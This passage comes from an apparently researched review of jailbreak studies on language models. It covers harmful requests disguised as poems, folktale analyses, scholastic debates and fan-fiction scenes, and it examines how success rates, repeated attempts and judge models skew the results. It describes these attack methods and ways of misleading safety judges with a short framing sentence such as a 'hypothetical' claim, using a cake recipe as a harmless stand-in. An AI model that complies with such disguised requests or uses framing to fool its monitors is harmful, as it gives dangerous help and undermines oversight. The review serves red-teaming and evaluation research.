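The GPT-5 family fits the claim that smaller models are safer. Its models gave zero, one and two unsafe answers to the hand-written poems, differences too small to count as evidence, but on the converted prompts the full model gave about 74 unsafe answers and nano about 18. The Gemini and Mistral families lean the same way on both sets, though by small margins on the converted prompts. In the Claude family, the smallest model was the safest, but the middle one was the least safe. The Grok and gpt-oss results go against the claim on both sets, and the larger gpt-oss model was much safer than the smaller one. Which of Qwen's two models was safer depended on the set.

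The researchers offer three explanations for this pattern. Smaller models may be worse at decoding metaphor and so miss the harmful request. They may also refuse by default when an input is strange or ambiguous. Larger models may respond so fully to a poem's literary demands that their safety training has less effect.

These explanations make different predictions, so further tests could distinguish them. A small model that can't follow a poem should often give a harmless answer that misses the point, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64 in Wei and colleagues' experiments. A small model that refuses whatever it finds strange should also refuse harmless poems. The published rates count both misreadings and refusals as "safe", so they don't separate the two. The third explanation doesn't easily account for Anthropic's larger models, which interpret text well but still gave few unsafe answers to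 the converted prompts. Bisconti and colleagues accept that suitable training can remove any link between a model's capability and its vulnerability to verse.

Later results from the same lab do not show a consistent size effect either. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models with five literary disguises, none of them verse. GPT-5.4 mini gave unsafe answers to 22.5% of the disguised requests and the full GPT-5.4 to 30.2%, in line with the earlier claim. Among Anthropic's models, however, the smallest did worst. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 25.5%, compared with 9.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 15.6% for Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 had been the most resistant of all the models to converted poems, so its resistance evidently did not extend to other literary forms.

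### Whether only the verse changed

In the hand-written part of the 2025 study, models gave unsafe answers to 20 poems 62% of the time, but the researchers report no results for the same requests in prose. The effect of verse alone can't be measured from these results, because it depends on how often the same models would have answered those requests in plain language.

The Icaro Lab follow-up *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) examines how one open model, Qwen3-14B, processes poetry. To calibrate their method, the researchers used 20 matched pairs of poems and prose requests from the same four risk areas as the 2025 poems, and labelled the answers by hand. The model gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions.

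That result appears in an appendix, and the paper draws no conclusion from it. Twenty pairs are too few to show that verse has no effect. If the poems and the prose versions count as independent samples, the difference of one answer has a margin of error of almost plus or minus 30 percentage points. The prose result is still a reason for caution about the 62%. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 30% of these plain requests, nearly three times its rate on plain AILuminate prompts. If the other models would also have given unsafe answers to some of the plain versions of the hand-written poems, part of the 62% was not due to the verse. Qwen3-14B is a fairly small model, though, and GPT-5 or Claude might have refused all 20 in prose.

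The same model behaved quite differently on the large set, giving unsafe answers to 125 of 1,197 prose prompts (10.4%) and 563 of 1,200 poems (46.9%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Sorokoletova and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode and limited each answer to 50 tokens (word fragments), or a few dozen words. An answer that short can show that a model has begun to comply, but it seldom shows how useful the rest would have been.

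Verse alone may still not explain the large gap. The follow-up prints the instruction given to DeepSeek-R1, the model that rewrote the prompts as poems. Under that instruction, each poem had to keep the prompt's original intent and also ask for practical guidance. Bisconti and colleagues describe a standardized instruction for the same 1,200 prompts and do not appear to have used a different one.

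Some AILuminate prompts don't ask for practical guidance. In the cake example, suppose the original prompt is "Is it hard to bake a sponge cake?" A model can answer that it takes some practice, and a judge looking for recipes will mark the answer safe. If the rewritten poem asks how to bake the cake, the same model may supply the quantities and the oven temperature. Some of the increase in unsafe answers therefore comes from the poem asking for more than the original prompt did. The instruction would add little to a prompt that already asked for a method, so the size of the distortion depends on the mix of prompts. The published averages don't separate the two kinds.

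The addition could also work against the attacker, because a more explicit request for instructions gives a model a clearer reason to refuse. Some poems may have failed for this reason. Since changing what the user asks for can affect the result either way, the test needs a prose control. The same model could rewrite every prompt twice under the same instruction, once as a poem and once as ordinary prose of equal length. The difference in results between the two versions would be much closer to the effect of verse.

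The poems in the follow-up were also 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts on average, and they replaced explicit terms with softer ones. Replacing words could fairly count as style because poets do it, but a prose paraphrase can avoid the same terms. The lab's later tests suggest that vocabulary mattered more than rhyme.

Bisconti and colleagues have a reasonable case that the verse itself raised the unsafe rate. Very few of their poems failed the hazard-category check. The unsafe rate rose in all twelve categories and for nearly every model, whatever method its developer had used for safety training. Slightly more demanding requests alone seem unlikely to have raised the rate for DeepSeek's models from 10% in prose to 72% in verse. However, the hazard check doesn't rule out that explanation, since a poem could contain a more demanding request than the original prompt and still pass. The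 agreement across models doesn't rule it out either, because they all received the same poems, including anything the rewriting had added to the requests.

An independent experiment with stricter controls found much smaller effects from changes of form. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in the original English and in four rewordings: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. They fixed the wording in advance and produced three of the four rewordings with translation software, because a chat model may refuse to rewrite a harmful request or may distort it. A judge model then checked whether each version kept the original intent.

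No rewording increased unsafe answers from all five models. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a statistically significant difference, and only one of those was an increase, for GPT-4o mini in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests and to between 6.5% and 14.3% of the reworded ones, but in the poetry study, verse raised its rate of unsafe answers from 10.15% to 66.73%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only other model in both studies, showed the same contrast.

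Although the averages in that experiment were low, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe response in at least one of the others. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, and none of the safe responses became unsafe, so random variation does not explain the changes. Dropping the rewordings that had failed the intent check made almost no difference to the results.

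None of those rewordings used metaphor or looked like literature, so the experiment does not contradict the poetry result. A poem may be much further from the examples used to train a model to refuse. Still, the contrast makes it harder to assume that any harmless-looking rewording will produce a jump of 35 points. The experiment also suggests a way to check the poetry data. Judges could score each poem against its original request, drop the poems that ask for more or less, and recalculate the rates. Until someone does that, the large set is good evidence that these rewrites defeat refusal training in many models, but weaker evidence of how much of the effect comes from verse.

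### Verse in other languages and on newer models

Bisconti and colleagues tested poems in English and Italian. Their results for each model combine the two languages, so they don't show whether poems work better in one than in the other.

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) discusses how the method might carry over to Portuguese but reports no tests or new data. João Queiroz, a Brazilian scholar of literature and signs, argues that researchers should test the language because some 260 million people speak it and its poetic traditions differ from those of English. Models may also have seen fewer refusal examples in Portuguese, which would make them more vulnerable in that language, but he presents this as an open question. The effect could go either way, since Said and Sani found that one model was less safe in Hausa than in English and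 another was safer.

Queiroz's paper is more useful as a criticism of the original design. Bisconti and colleagues treated "poetry" as a single thing and did not vary metre, rhyme or line breaks separately, so their results can't show which features matter. Queiroz proposes testing poems in fixed Portuguese metres, with lines of seven to twelve syllables, while also controlling the stresses and how vowels run together. The testers would first have to agree on rules for counting syllables, because readers can count the same Portuguese line as nine or ten depending on how they treat neighbouring vowels.

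He also asks whether verse is necessary. Experimental prose in the manner of Gertrude Stein or James Joyce breaks the habits of ordinary writing just as thoroughly, and it lacks the line breaks that make a poem easy to recognize. He suspects it would work even better. Even if it only matched poetry, that would mean the unfamiliar language matters more than the poetic form. He objects that language models both wrote the poems and judged the answers, and that other researchers cannot check the work because the poems are unpublished.

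The large effect on Qwen3-14B extends the result to a model outside the original 25, but the same lab ran the test and used the same rewriting method. No outside group appears to have repeated the verse experiment on models released in 2026. Galisai and colleagues tested newer systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that many still answered harmful requests disguised in literary form. Their prompts also gave the model a text to interpret, which the poems had not done in the same way.

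## Stories and texts to be interpreted

A request for a cake recipe written as a poem is still a request for a recipe. In an interpretive-task attack, such as the story of the baker and her daughter, the user instead asks for an analysis, translation or reconstruction of a text. The answer reads like commentary on the story but contains instructions that anyone could use to bake the cake.

How much information the model adds depends on how much the story already contains. If the story includes the four eggs and twenty-five minutes in the oven, a summary only repeats what the user typed. If the story leaves out these details and the daughter just learns "the old way", a model that fills them in has supplied the recipe. A judge model that checks for instructions would mark both answers unsafe.

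### Forty stories and a theory of folktales

In January 2026, Icaro Lab, the group behind the verse study, published a test of this method, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories by hand, worked a harmful procedure into each plot, and asked models to analyse the stories using the theory of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist. Propp argued that Russian folktales share a sequence of 31 plot functions, such as a villain's attack or the hero receiving guidance. The characters and details change from tale to tale, so an analysis has to say which details fill each function. In the cake story, the mother's lesson is the guidance, and a thorough account of it would include the method she teaches.

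The researchers sent each story as a single message to 26 models, the 25 from the verse study plus Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Overall, 71.3% of the answers were unsafe. The rates ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the paper's introduction gives 35%) to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout, and 20 of the 26 models exceeded 50%.

Several of the paper's tables show the same overall figure of 71.3% but have captions that refer to the ten best-performing prompts. Those captions appear to be mistakes, because the figure covers all 40 stories. The two Qwen models have a combined rate of 91.2%, which fits 73 unsafe answers out of the 80 that two models would give to 40 stories. With ten stories, they would give only 20 answers, so their combined rate would be a multiple of five percentage points. The list of individual models, whose caption does refer to all 40 stories, averages 71.0%, close to the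 overall figure.

The study by Bisconti and colleagues does not show how much the stories raised the rate of unsafe answers. They predicted that the analysis task would succeed more often than direct requests or ordinary fiction with the same content, but they report no results for direct requests or ordinary fiction. The nearest comparison is with the lab's 20 hand-written poems, which covered the same four areas of risk and succeeded 62% of the time. OpenAI's three GPT-5 models each gave unsafe answers to at most two of the poems, but to between 35% and 43% of the stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems and to 86% of the stories. The comparison is loose because the poems and stories made different requests. The stories also contained harmful content, so an answer could be labeled unsafe partly for summarizing it.

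Larger models were not clearly more vulnerable, averaging 71.8% compared with 66.4% for small ones. When models refused, they usually declined the analysis in general terms or gave a very short answer, and rarely pointed out the harmful content. The researchers suggest that these refusals came more from general caution than from recognizing the attack, but they give no counts, and a model could recognize a harmful procedure without mentioning it.

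### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

In April 2026, the same lab extended the idea to a much larger set of prompts. For the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, Galisai and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite harmful prompts from AILuminate in five ways, each of which pairs an unusual text with a task.

| Kind of rewriting | Text | Task | A cake equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tales | A cyberpunk story | Analyse the plot using Propp's theory | A baker's daughter saves the family shop with a sponge |
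| Semiosphere | Dense bureaucratic prose | Translate it into clear language | A ministry circular on aerated egg products |
| Hermeneutics | A text with the goal scattered through it in fragments | Reconstruct the hidden meaning | A sermon with stray remarks about butter and heat |
| Scholasticism | A theological debate in archaic terms | Resolve the debate | Two friars dispute how a sponge ought to rise |
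| Stream of consciousness | A rambling memoir | Psychoanalyse the writer and infer what they will do | A baker's thoughts on the morning of a wedding |

Across 31 models, 3.84% of answers to the original prompts were unsafe, compared with 55.14% of answers to the rewritten ones. Scholastic debates had the highest success rate, 64.68%, and streams of consciousness the lowest, 36.83%.

The paper's abstract gives a slightly different overall figure, 55.75%. This matches the unweighted average of the 31 models' rates on the rewritten prompts alone, whereas 55.14% appears to pool all the answers to those prompts. The abstract's figure can't include the original prompts, because they would pull it below 55.14%. The figures to compare are therefore 3.84% for the original prompts and 55.14% for the rewritten ones.

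Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.73% of the rewritten prompts, the lowest rate of any developer. MiniMax came next at 29.24%, OpenAI and Qwen were at about 42%, and several developers exceeded 65%. A model that handled the plain prompts well could still do badly on the rewritten ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave unsafe answers to 74.1% of the rewritten prompts, a rise of 72.5 percentage points, which implies a rate below 2% on the originals. Anthropic's rate rose by about 14 points, which implies a starting rate of nearly 3%.

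At least five models took both this test and the lab's test of machine-written verse, which also used AILuminate prompts. All five had higher rates on this one. The rate for gpt-oss-120b, for example, rose from 8.9% with verse to 55.6%. The rewriting model and the judges changed between the tests, but a difference this large suggests that an interpretive task can jailbreak models on which verse alone seldom works.

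### How much of the gap comes from the disguise

Some of the 51-point gap between original and rewritten prompts may exist because developers had already trained models on the originals. Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, raised this possibility in an interview for PC Gamer's *AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build a bomb*, where he said the original prompts are very explicit and public. If so, a new set of plain requests would have drawn unsafe answers more than 3.84% of the time, and the gap would be smaller.

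The added tasks also steer models towards giving a procedure. In the scholastic version, for instance, the model has to produce a modern protocol as the outcome of the debate. Galisai and colleagues designed the tasks to produce output similar to the answer to an explicit question, but some of the original prompts may not have asked for instructions, which was also a problem with the lab's poems.

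The scoring probably widened the gap further. The researchers gave the judges the model's answer but not the original request, so the judges couldn't check whether the answer served the original goal. They also told the judges to count an answer as safe only if it refused, at least implicitly, and to mark doubtful cases unsafe. A harmless essay about the friars' debate that never declined anything might count as doubtful. This rule would matter less for the original prompts, which models usually refuse outright.

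These problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. All the models faced the same kinds of disguise under the same scoring rules, yet their rates of unsafe answers ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the rules evidently made it possible to give a safe answer. As PC Gamer points out, the paper doesn't include the unsafe answers, so outsiders can't judge how accurate or usable they were.

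The researchers told the magazine that they had contacted the developers, received no response and then released the prompts. Others can now repeat the test, and Inspect Evals' *AHB* page, part of a UK government collection of AI evaluations, gives instructions for running it. Developers can also train on the released prompts, so a low score from a future model may reflect familiarity with the five disguises more than a general ability to recognize disguised requests.

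### Scenes in the manner of fan fiction

A user can also disguise a request by asking the model to write a story. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Voices Across Registers*, studied this using fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters. They collected short passages from Archive of Our Own, a large public archive, in twelve subgenres, including screenplays, letters and diaries, slow-burn romances, and coffee-shop stories. GPT-5.4 mini used the passages to write prompts that asked for a scene in the same style, with the harmful act as part of the action. If baking a cake were the harmful act, the prompt might ask for a coffee-shop romance in which one character bakes a sponge for the other.

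The researchers call each subgenre a register, the characteristic language of a community or kind of writing. They tested 290 harmful requests from two public sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Six of the eight target models were small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and the other two were Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Four judges scored the answers, and an attack counted as successful if at least two judged it successful.

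The fan-fiction prompts succeeded 73.1% of the time on average, compared with 27.8% for six existing jailbreak templates, which included verse, nested stories and a persona. Screenplays worked best, and romances between former enemies worked worst. The advantage varied greatly by model. Qwen3.5-9B went from 15.3% with the existing templates to 90.7% with fan fiction, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 53.3% to 56.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear to come from a sample of only 30 requests, so they are less certain than the others.

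The increase from 27.8% to 73.1% shows that fan fiction worked better than other disguises. The study has no results for direct requests, so it doesn't show how much more effective fan fiction was than asking directly.

#### Length, register and the fictional frame

The fan-fiction prompts were longer than many of the existing templates, so Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite those templates to a similar length. On average across the eight models, the fan-fiction prompts succeeded 3.11 times as often as the original templates and 2.21 times as often as the longer versions. Length, or something else that changed in the rewriting, accounts for part of the advantage. In a regression that controlled for length, fan-fiction prompts still had about six times the odds of success, but longer prompts also did better on every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

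The researchers then combined the twelve registers with seven structures, six from the existing jailbreaks and one a plain request for a scene. Adding a register multiplied each existing jailbreak's success rate by between 1.7 and 5.3. The plain scene request succeeded 76.9% of the time, and only a structure that called for vivid narrative did better, at 83.4%. Adding verse to the fan fiction gave only 60.1%, so adding more literary devices did not always help.

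Luo and colleagues conclude that register, more than length or structure, causes the safety gap. But every fan-fiction prompt also includes an instruction to write fiction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subgenre's voice from the effect of the permission that a fictional scene seems to give. One of the lengthened templates calls for vivid narrative but contains no fan-fiction passages. It succeeded on 66% of HarmBench requests and 72% of JailbreakBench requests, while fan fiction averaged 74% and 72%. A long, vivid piece of ordinary fiction may therefore work nearly as well.

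The registers differed measurably from one another. Using short strings of characters, a simple classifier identified the register of 98.6% of prompts about unfamiliar requests. Using features such as sentence length and punctuation, it identified only 38.6%, though guessing would have scored about 8%. Prompts were recognizable mostly by their vocabulary and spelling, and less by their sentence structure.

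When a user asks for a scene, a judge might mistake dark fiction for usable instructions. To check this, one member of the research team read 200 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts and counted only usable harmful content as a success. The reader confirmed 99 of the 100 answers that the judges had counted as successes, but also found 48 successes among the 100 they had counted as failures. The judges were therefore more likely to miss harmful answers than to mistake stories for them. The check is useful, but it isn't independent because it relied on a single reader from the team.

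### Whether a new task is still a new style

Galisai and colleagues call their benchmark a test of "stylistic robustness", but the rewritten prompts change the task as well as the style. The researchers say that the benchmark exploits both mismatched generalization and competing objectives. The friars' archaic language may be far from anything in a model's refusal training, and the instruction to resolve their debate gives the model an apparently legitimate task that it can't complete if it refuses. Bisconti and colleagues likewise say that their stories add a fictional frame and a structured task to the change of style already present in verse.

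These attacks are therefore best treated as a change of style combined with a change of task. Four versions of the cake request would help show how much each part contributes:

| | Direct request | Interpretive task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Ask for a sponge recipe | Supply a plain account of a baker's morning and ask for an explanation of her method |
| Archaic language | Ask for the recipe in the language of the friars | Supply the friars' debate and ask for a resolution |

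Style would be enough if the archaic request worked by itself, while the task would explain most of the effect if the plain account worked as well as the debate. The benchmark compares only the top-left version with the bottom-right one, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

The gap between its most and least successful disguises doesn't show whether style is responsible either. Scholastic debates beat stream-of-consciousness memoirs by 28 percentage points, possibly because of the friars' language. But the scholastic task also requires a protocol, while the memoir task requires the model to infer what a person will do, so the gap may depend on how directly each task calls for a method. In Xu's experiment with Chinese dialects, framing mattered far more than language, which gives some reason to suspect that the task explains the gap.

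*DeflectBench* (2026) gives separate evidence that the kind of output requested can affect refusal. It asked four leading commercial models to write fallacious arguments about the same 80 claims, varying the framing of the request and the type of fallacy. Both affected refusal more than the content of the claims did, and refusal rates within a single model varied by nearly 100 percentage points. Judge models labelled the responses, and no humans checked the labels. Writing a bad argument is also a milder request than most in the jailbreak tests, so models may change their responses more readily.

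Changing the genre of a request without adding an interpretive task has had little success on some newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested several fixed transformations, including one that framed the request as an encyclopedia article. Even if that version accounted for all of the fixed transformations' successes on Claude Opus 4.8, it would have succeeded only about 1% of the time. The paper did not test stories or debates that the model had to interpret, so it does not show whether these newer Claude models would resist those as well.

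## What a reported success rate measures

Past-tense questions to GPT-4o and requests for fan-fiction scenes both have a reported success rate of about 73%, but the two figures measure different things. The past-tense figure is the share of requests for which at least one of up to 20 rewordings got an answer without a stock refusal phrase. The fan-fiction figure is an average over eight models, and an answer counted as a success if at least two of four judge models classified it as one. The similar figures are therefore not evidence that the two styles work equally well.

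Chouldechova and colleagues compare this problem with a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that wouldn't show the new drug was better. Comparisons between jailbreaks often mix different measures in the same way, but this is harder to notice because every study calls its result an attack success rate.

### Repeated attempts

Andriushchenko and Flammarion got unsafe answers from GPT-4o to 57% of their past-tense requests on the first attempt and 88% within 20. If a request has the same chance p of success on every independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in K attempts is

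1 − (1 − p)^K

If every request had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of a request failing all 20 attempts would be 0.43^20, or about one in 21 million. The success rate would have passed 88% by the third attempt and reached almost 100% by the tenth. Instead, 12 of the 100 requests failed all 20 attempts. Error in the 57% figure can't explain this, because even with a 40% chance, almost every request would succeed within 20 attempts.

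The requests must therefore have differed in their chance of success. Some probably worked on nearly every attempt and others almost never. The table shows three ways these chances could be distributed, each averaging 57% on the first attempt.

| Attempts | Every request has a 57% chance | 12 requests have no chance, 88 have a 65% chance | Chances vary widely, many near 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
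| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 78% |
| 20 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 94% |

The last two columns both match the published figures but have different implications for safety. In the middle column, GPT-4o never complies with 12 requests, while in the last, a persistent attacker eventually gets an answer to most of those 12. Twenty attempts are too few to tell which is right, since a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt still has an 82% chance of failing all 20 times. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's success rates often began to level off after ten attempts, which favours the middle column. But when they allowed 100 attempts on each of 50 requests from another test set, GPT-4o complied with every request at least once.

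The last column uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how probabilities are spread between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of curve to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. A Beta curve doesn't always fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others rarely, and many not once in 100, so the researchers had to add a separate group for requests with no chance of success.

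Success rates rise faster with repeated attempts for some jailbreaks than for others, so the number of attempts can decide which jailbreak looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed a ranking by changing how many answers each attack could draw. An attack that repeatedly reworded the request beat a nested science-fiction story by 64% to 32% when it could draw up to 25 answers and the story only one. With at most five answers each, the story won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

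Direct requests need as many attempts as the jailbreaks they are compared with. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. At least one answer counted as unsafe for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, though with a slightly different judge. Repeating a direct request may therefore work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack.

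In the past-tense study, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1% of direct requests. If 1% is the true average chance per attempt, 20 direct attempts could raise the rate to about 18% at most, far below the 88% for 20 past-tense attempts. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single success in 100 requests. Comparing single attempts doesn't require the estimate and still shows a very large effect, with a rate of 1% for direct requests and 57% for past-tense ones.

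### What the judge counts

In the past-tense study, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, 65% with Llama-3 70B and 73% with a rule-based judge. The rates differed partly because the judges used different definitions of success. The GPT-4 judge rated how fully an answer broke safety guidelines and completed the task. The Llama judge required harmful content with specific details. The rule-based judge only checked for stock refusal phrases.

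The success rate for direct requests was 1% with GPT-4 as the judge, 1% with Llama and 13% with the rule-based judge. The rise was therefore 87 percentage points with GPT-4, 64 with Llama and 60 with the rule-based judge. The rule-based judge gave a higher final rate than Llama but a smaller rise because it counted more answers to direct requests as successes.

Checking only for refusal phrases can greatly overstate a jailbreak's success rate when the jailbreak changes the task. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three small models, and translated the answers back into English. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when answers were checked against a list of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model checked them for specific, convincing help. In one set of 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained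 neither a refusal nor any help.

Even judges with the same definition make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a single-attempt success rate:

expected reported rate = (share of unsafe answers caught × true rate) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models each give unsafe answers half the time, and a judge correctly labels 80% of each model's answers. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, it will report a success rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, it will report 46%. The reported rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally unsafe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

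False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 such answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labelers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers flagged by one judge to be harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if it complied only partly or its instructions didn't work. In one comparison, the attack that relied on heavy resampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

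Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. That result overstates how often judges fail in ordinary use, because the researchers left out every answer the first judge had called safe, including most plain refusals. It is still a reason for caution in relying on a judge for doubtful answers, and the judges could be wrong even when they agreed.

### Judges that react to style

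A judge with the same error rates for plain and stylized answers would usually make the effect of style look smaller than it is. A judge whose error rates differ between the two can make an effect appear where there is none, or hide a real one.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' verdicts changed when fixed text was added before or after an otherwise unchanged answer. They used 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from a public collection, nine additions and eight judges. They also gave most judges the original answers again to measure how often each judge's verdict changed by chance.

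Some additions, such as a disclaimer or a sentence of ethical reflection, changed only the tone. Together, these reversed 2.1% of the correct verdicts by GPT-4o mini and 1.7% of those by Llama Guard 4, a model built to screen conversations for harm. The rates for the other language-model judges were 0.6% or lower. The ethical reflection was the most effective of the tone changes, reversing 4.8% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on harmful answers.

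The largest effects came from additions that also made a claim. When the opening was a refusal followed by a claim that the answer was hypothetical, GPT-4o mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", against a chance rate of 0.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. An opening that presented the material as part of a university course changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts. Another screening model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never exceeded its chance rate.

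GPT-4o mini's instructions already stated that an answer could begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. When Zhou and colleagues replaced them with a shorter set that included an instruction to ignore tone and framing, the 19.9% fell to 1.7%. A judge's sensitivity to style therefore depends on its instructions as well as the model. The researchers tested mostly small and mid-sized judges, so the figures may not apply to stronger ones.

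These additions were only a sentence or two long, but a literary jailbreak can change the style of a whole answer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them unsafe, as stories, news reports and bullet points. Human labels hardly changed. The judge from HarmBench, a public jailbreak test, missed 12% of the unsafe originals and 36% of the unsafe stories. WildGuard's misses rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more unsafe answers than before, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the safe ones, up from 12%.

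The HarmBench judge's error rates show how such a judge could distort a style experiment. The judge missed some unsafe answers, and it also wrongly flagged 22% of the safe originals and 14% of the safe stories. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 40% of requests, whether it replies plainly or with a story. With these error rates, the judge would report an unsafe rate of about 48% for the plain answers and 34% for the stories, so the model would seem to become safer when it tells stories. The error rates come from only 50 unsafe and 50 safe answers, so the example is a better guide to the size of the risk than to the result of any particular experiment.

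Verse and interpretive tasks are especially prone to this problem, because a stylized prompt often gets a stylized answer. A model might answer a poem in verse, or explain a debate between friars in theological language. If the judge misreads the answer, the error looks like an effect of the prompt. Such errors can lower or raise the reported success rate. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested safety judges in Chinese, found that some judges treated translation and rewriting as harmless tasks even when the output contained unsafe material. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark instructed its judges to mark doubtful answers unsafe, which could inflate the result.

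### Answers that count as unsafe but help little

A binary label treats a complete recipe and a vague remark about flour and heat as the same success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a graded score to separate them. A judge model first decides whether the answer refuses. It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and a program converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is

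score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores zero. Suppose an answer about sponge cake sounds authoritative but leaves out the quantities, and the judge gives it 4 for convincingness and 2 for specificity. These convert to 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.5. An incoherent answer can also score zero, even if it isn't a refusal.

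Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with the median of five human ratings on 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overrated answers by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the graded score overrated them by only 0.01. A judge prompt called PAIR, the basis for the GPT-4 judge in the past-tense study, overrated them by 0.15. The past-tense study turned its ratings into yes-or-no verdicts, so this doesn't mean its 88% figure is 15 points too high.

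A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusal may also make its answer worse, a side effect that the graded score helped bring to attention. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for questions translated into Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's answers were mostly empty or incoherent. In two further experiments, jailbreak prompts made models less capable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the o1 models sometimes answered their past-tense questions with only general information, and called for finer measures of usefulness.

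Graded scoring also has limits. A recipe with the wrong oven temperature can be specific and convincing but useless. An average score of 0.5 could mean that every answer was mediocre or that half were complete and half were refusals, so a study should also report how the scores are spread. The original checks against human ratings don't show that a different judge model will apply the same instructions equally well. The judge that flagged all 6,642 answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was a small model trained to produce StrongREJECT scores.

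### Which requests, and in which words

A success rate also depends on which harmful requests a study uses. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, asked for bomb-making instructions, so that one subject counts many times. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another set in which plain requests counted as successes between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Some of its supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on using dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activity.

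Even a well-chosen request is usually tested in only one wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou and colleagues tested 370 requests in five forms. The rewordings had small effects on average, but different requests failed in different forms, so testing only one form would miss some failures.

To keep the meaning fixed, they made each paraphrase by translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back again. They accepted it only if the wording had changed noticeably but not too much. For the mixed-language version, a program replaced English noun phrases with Chinese ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Some indirect questions had become too abstract to be equivalent, which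 may partly explain their low rate of unsafe answers.

The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | At least one of five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

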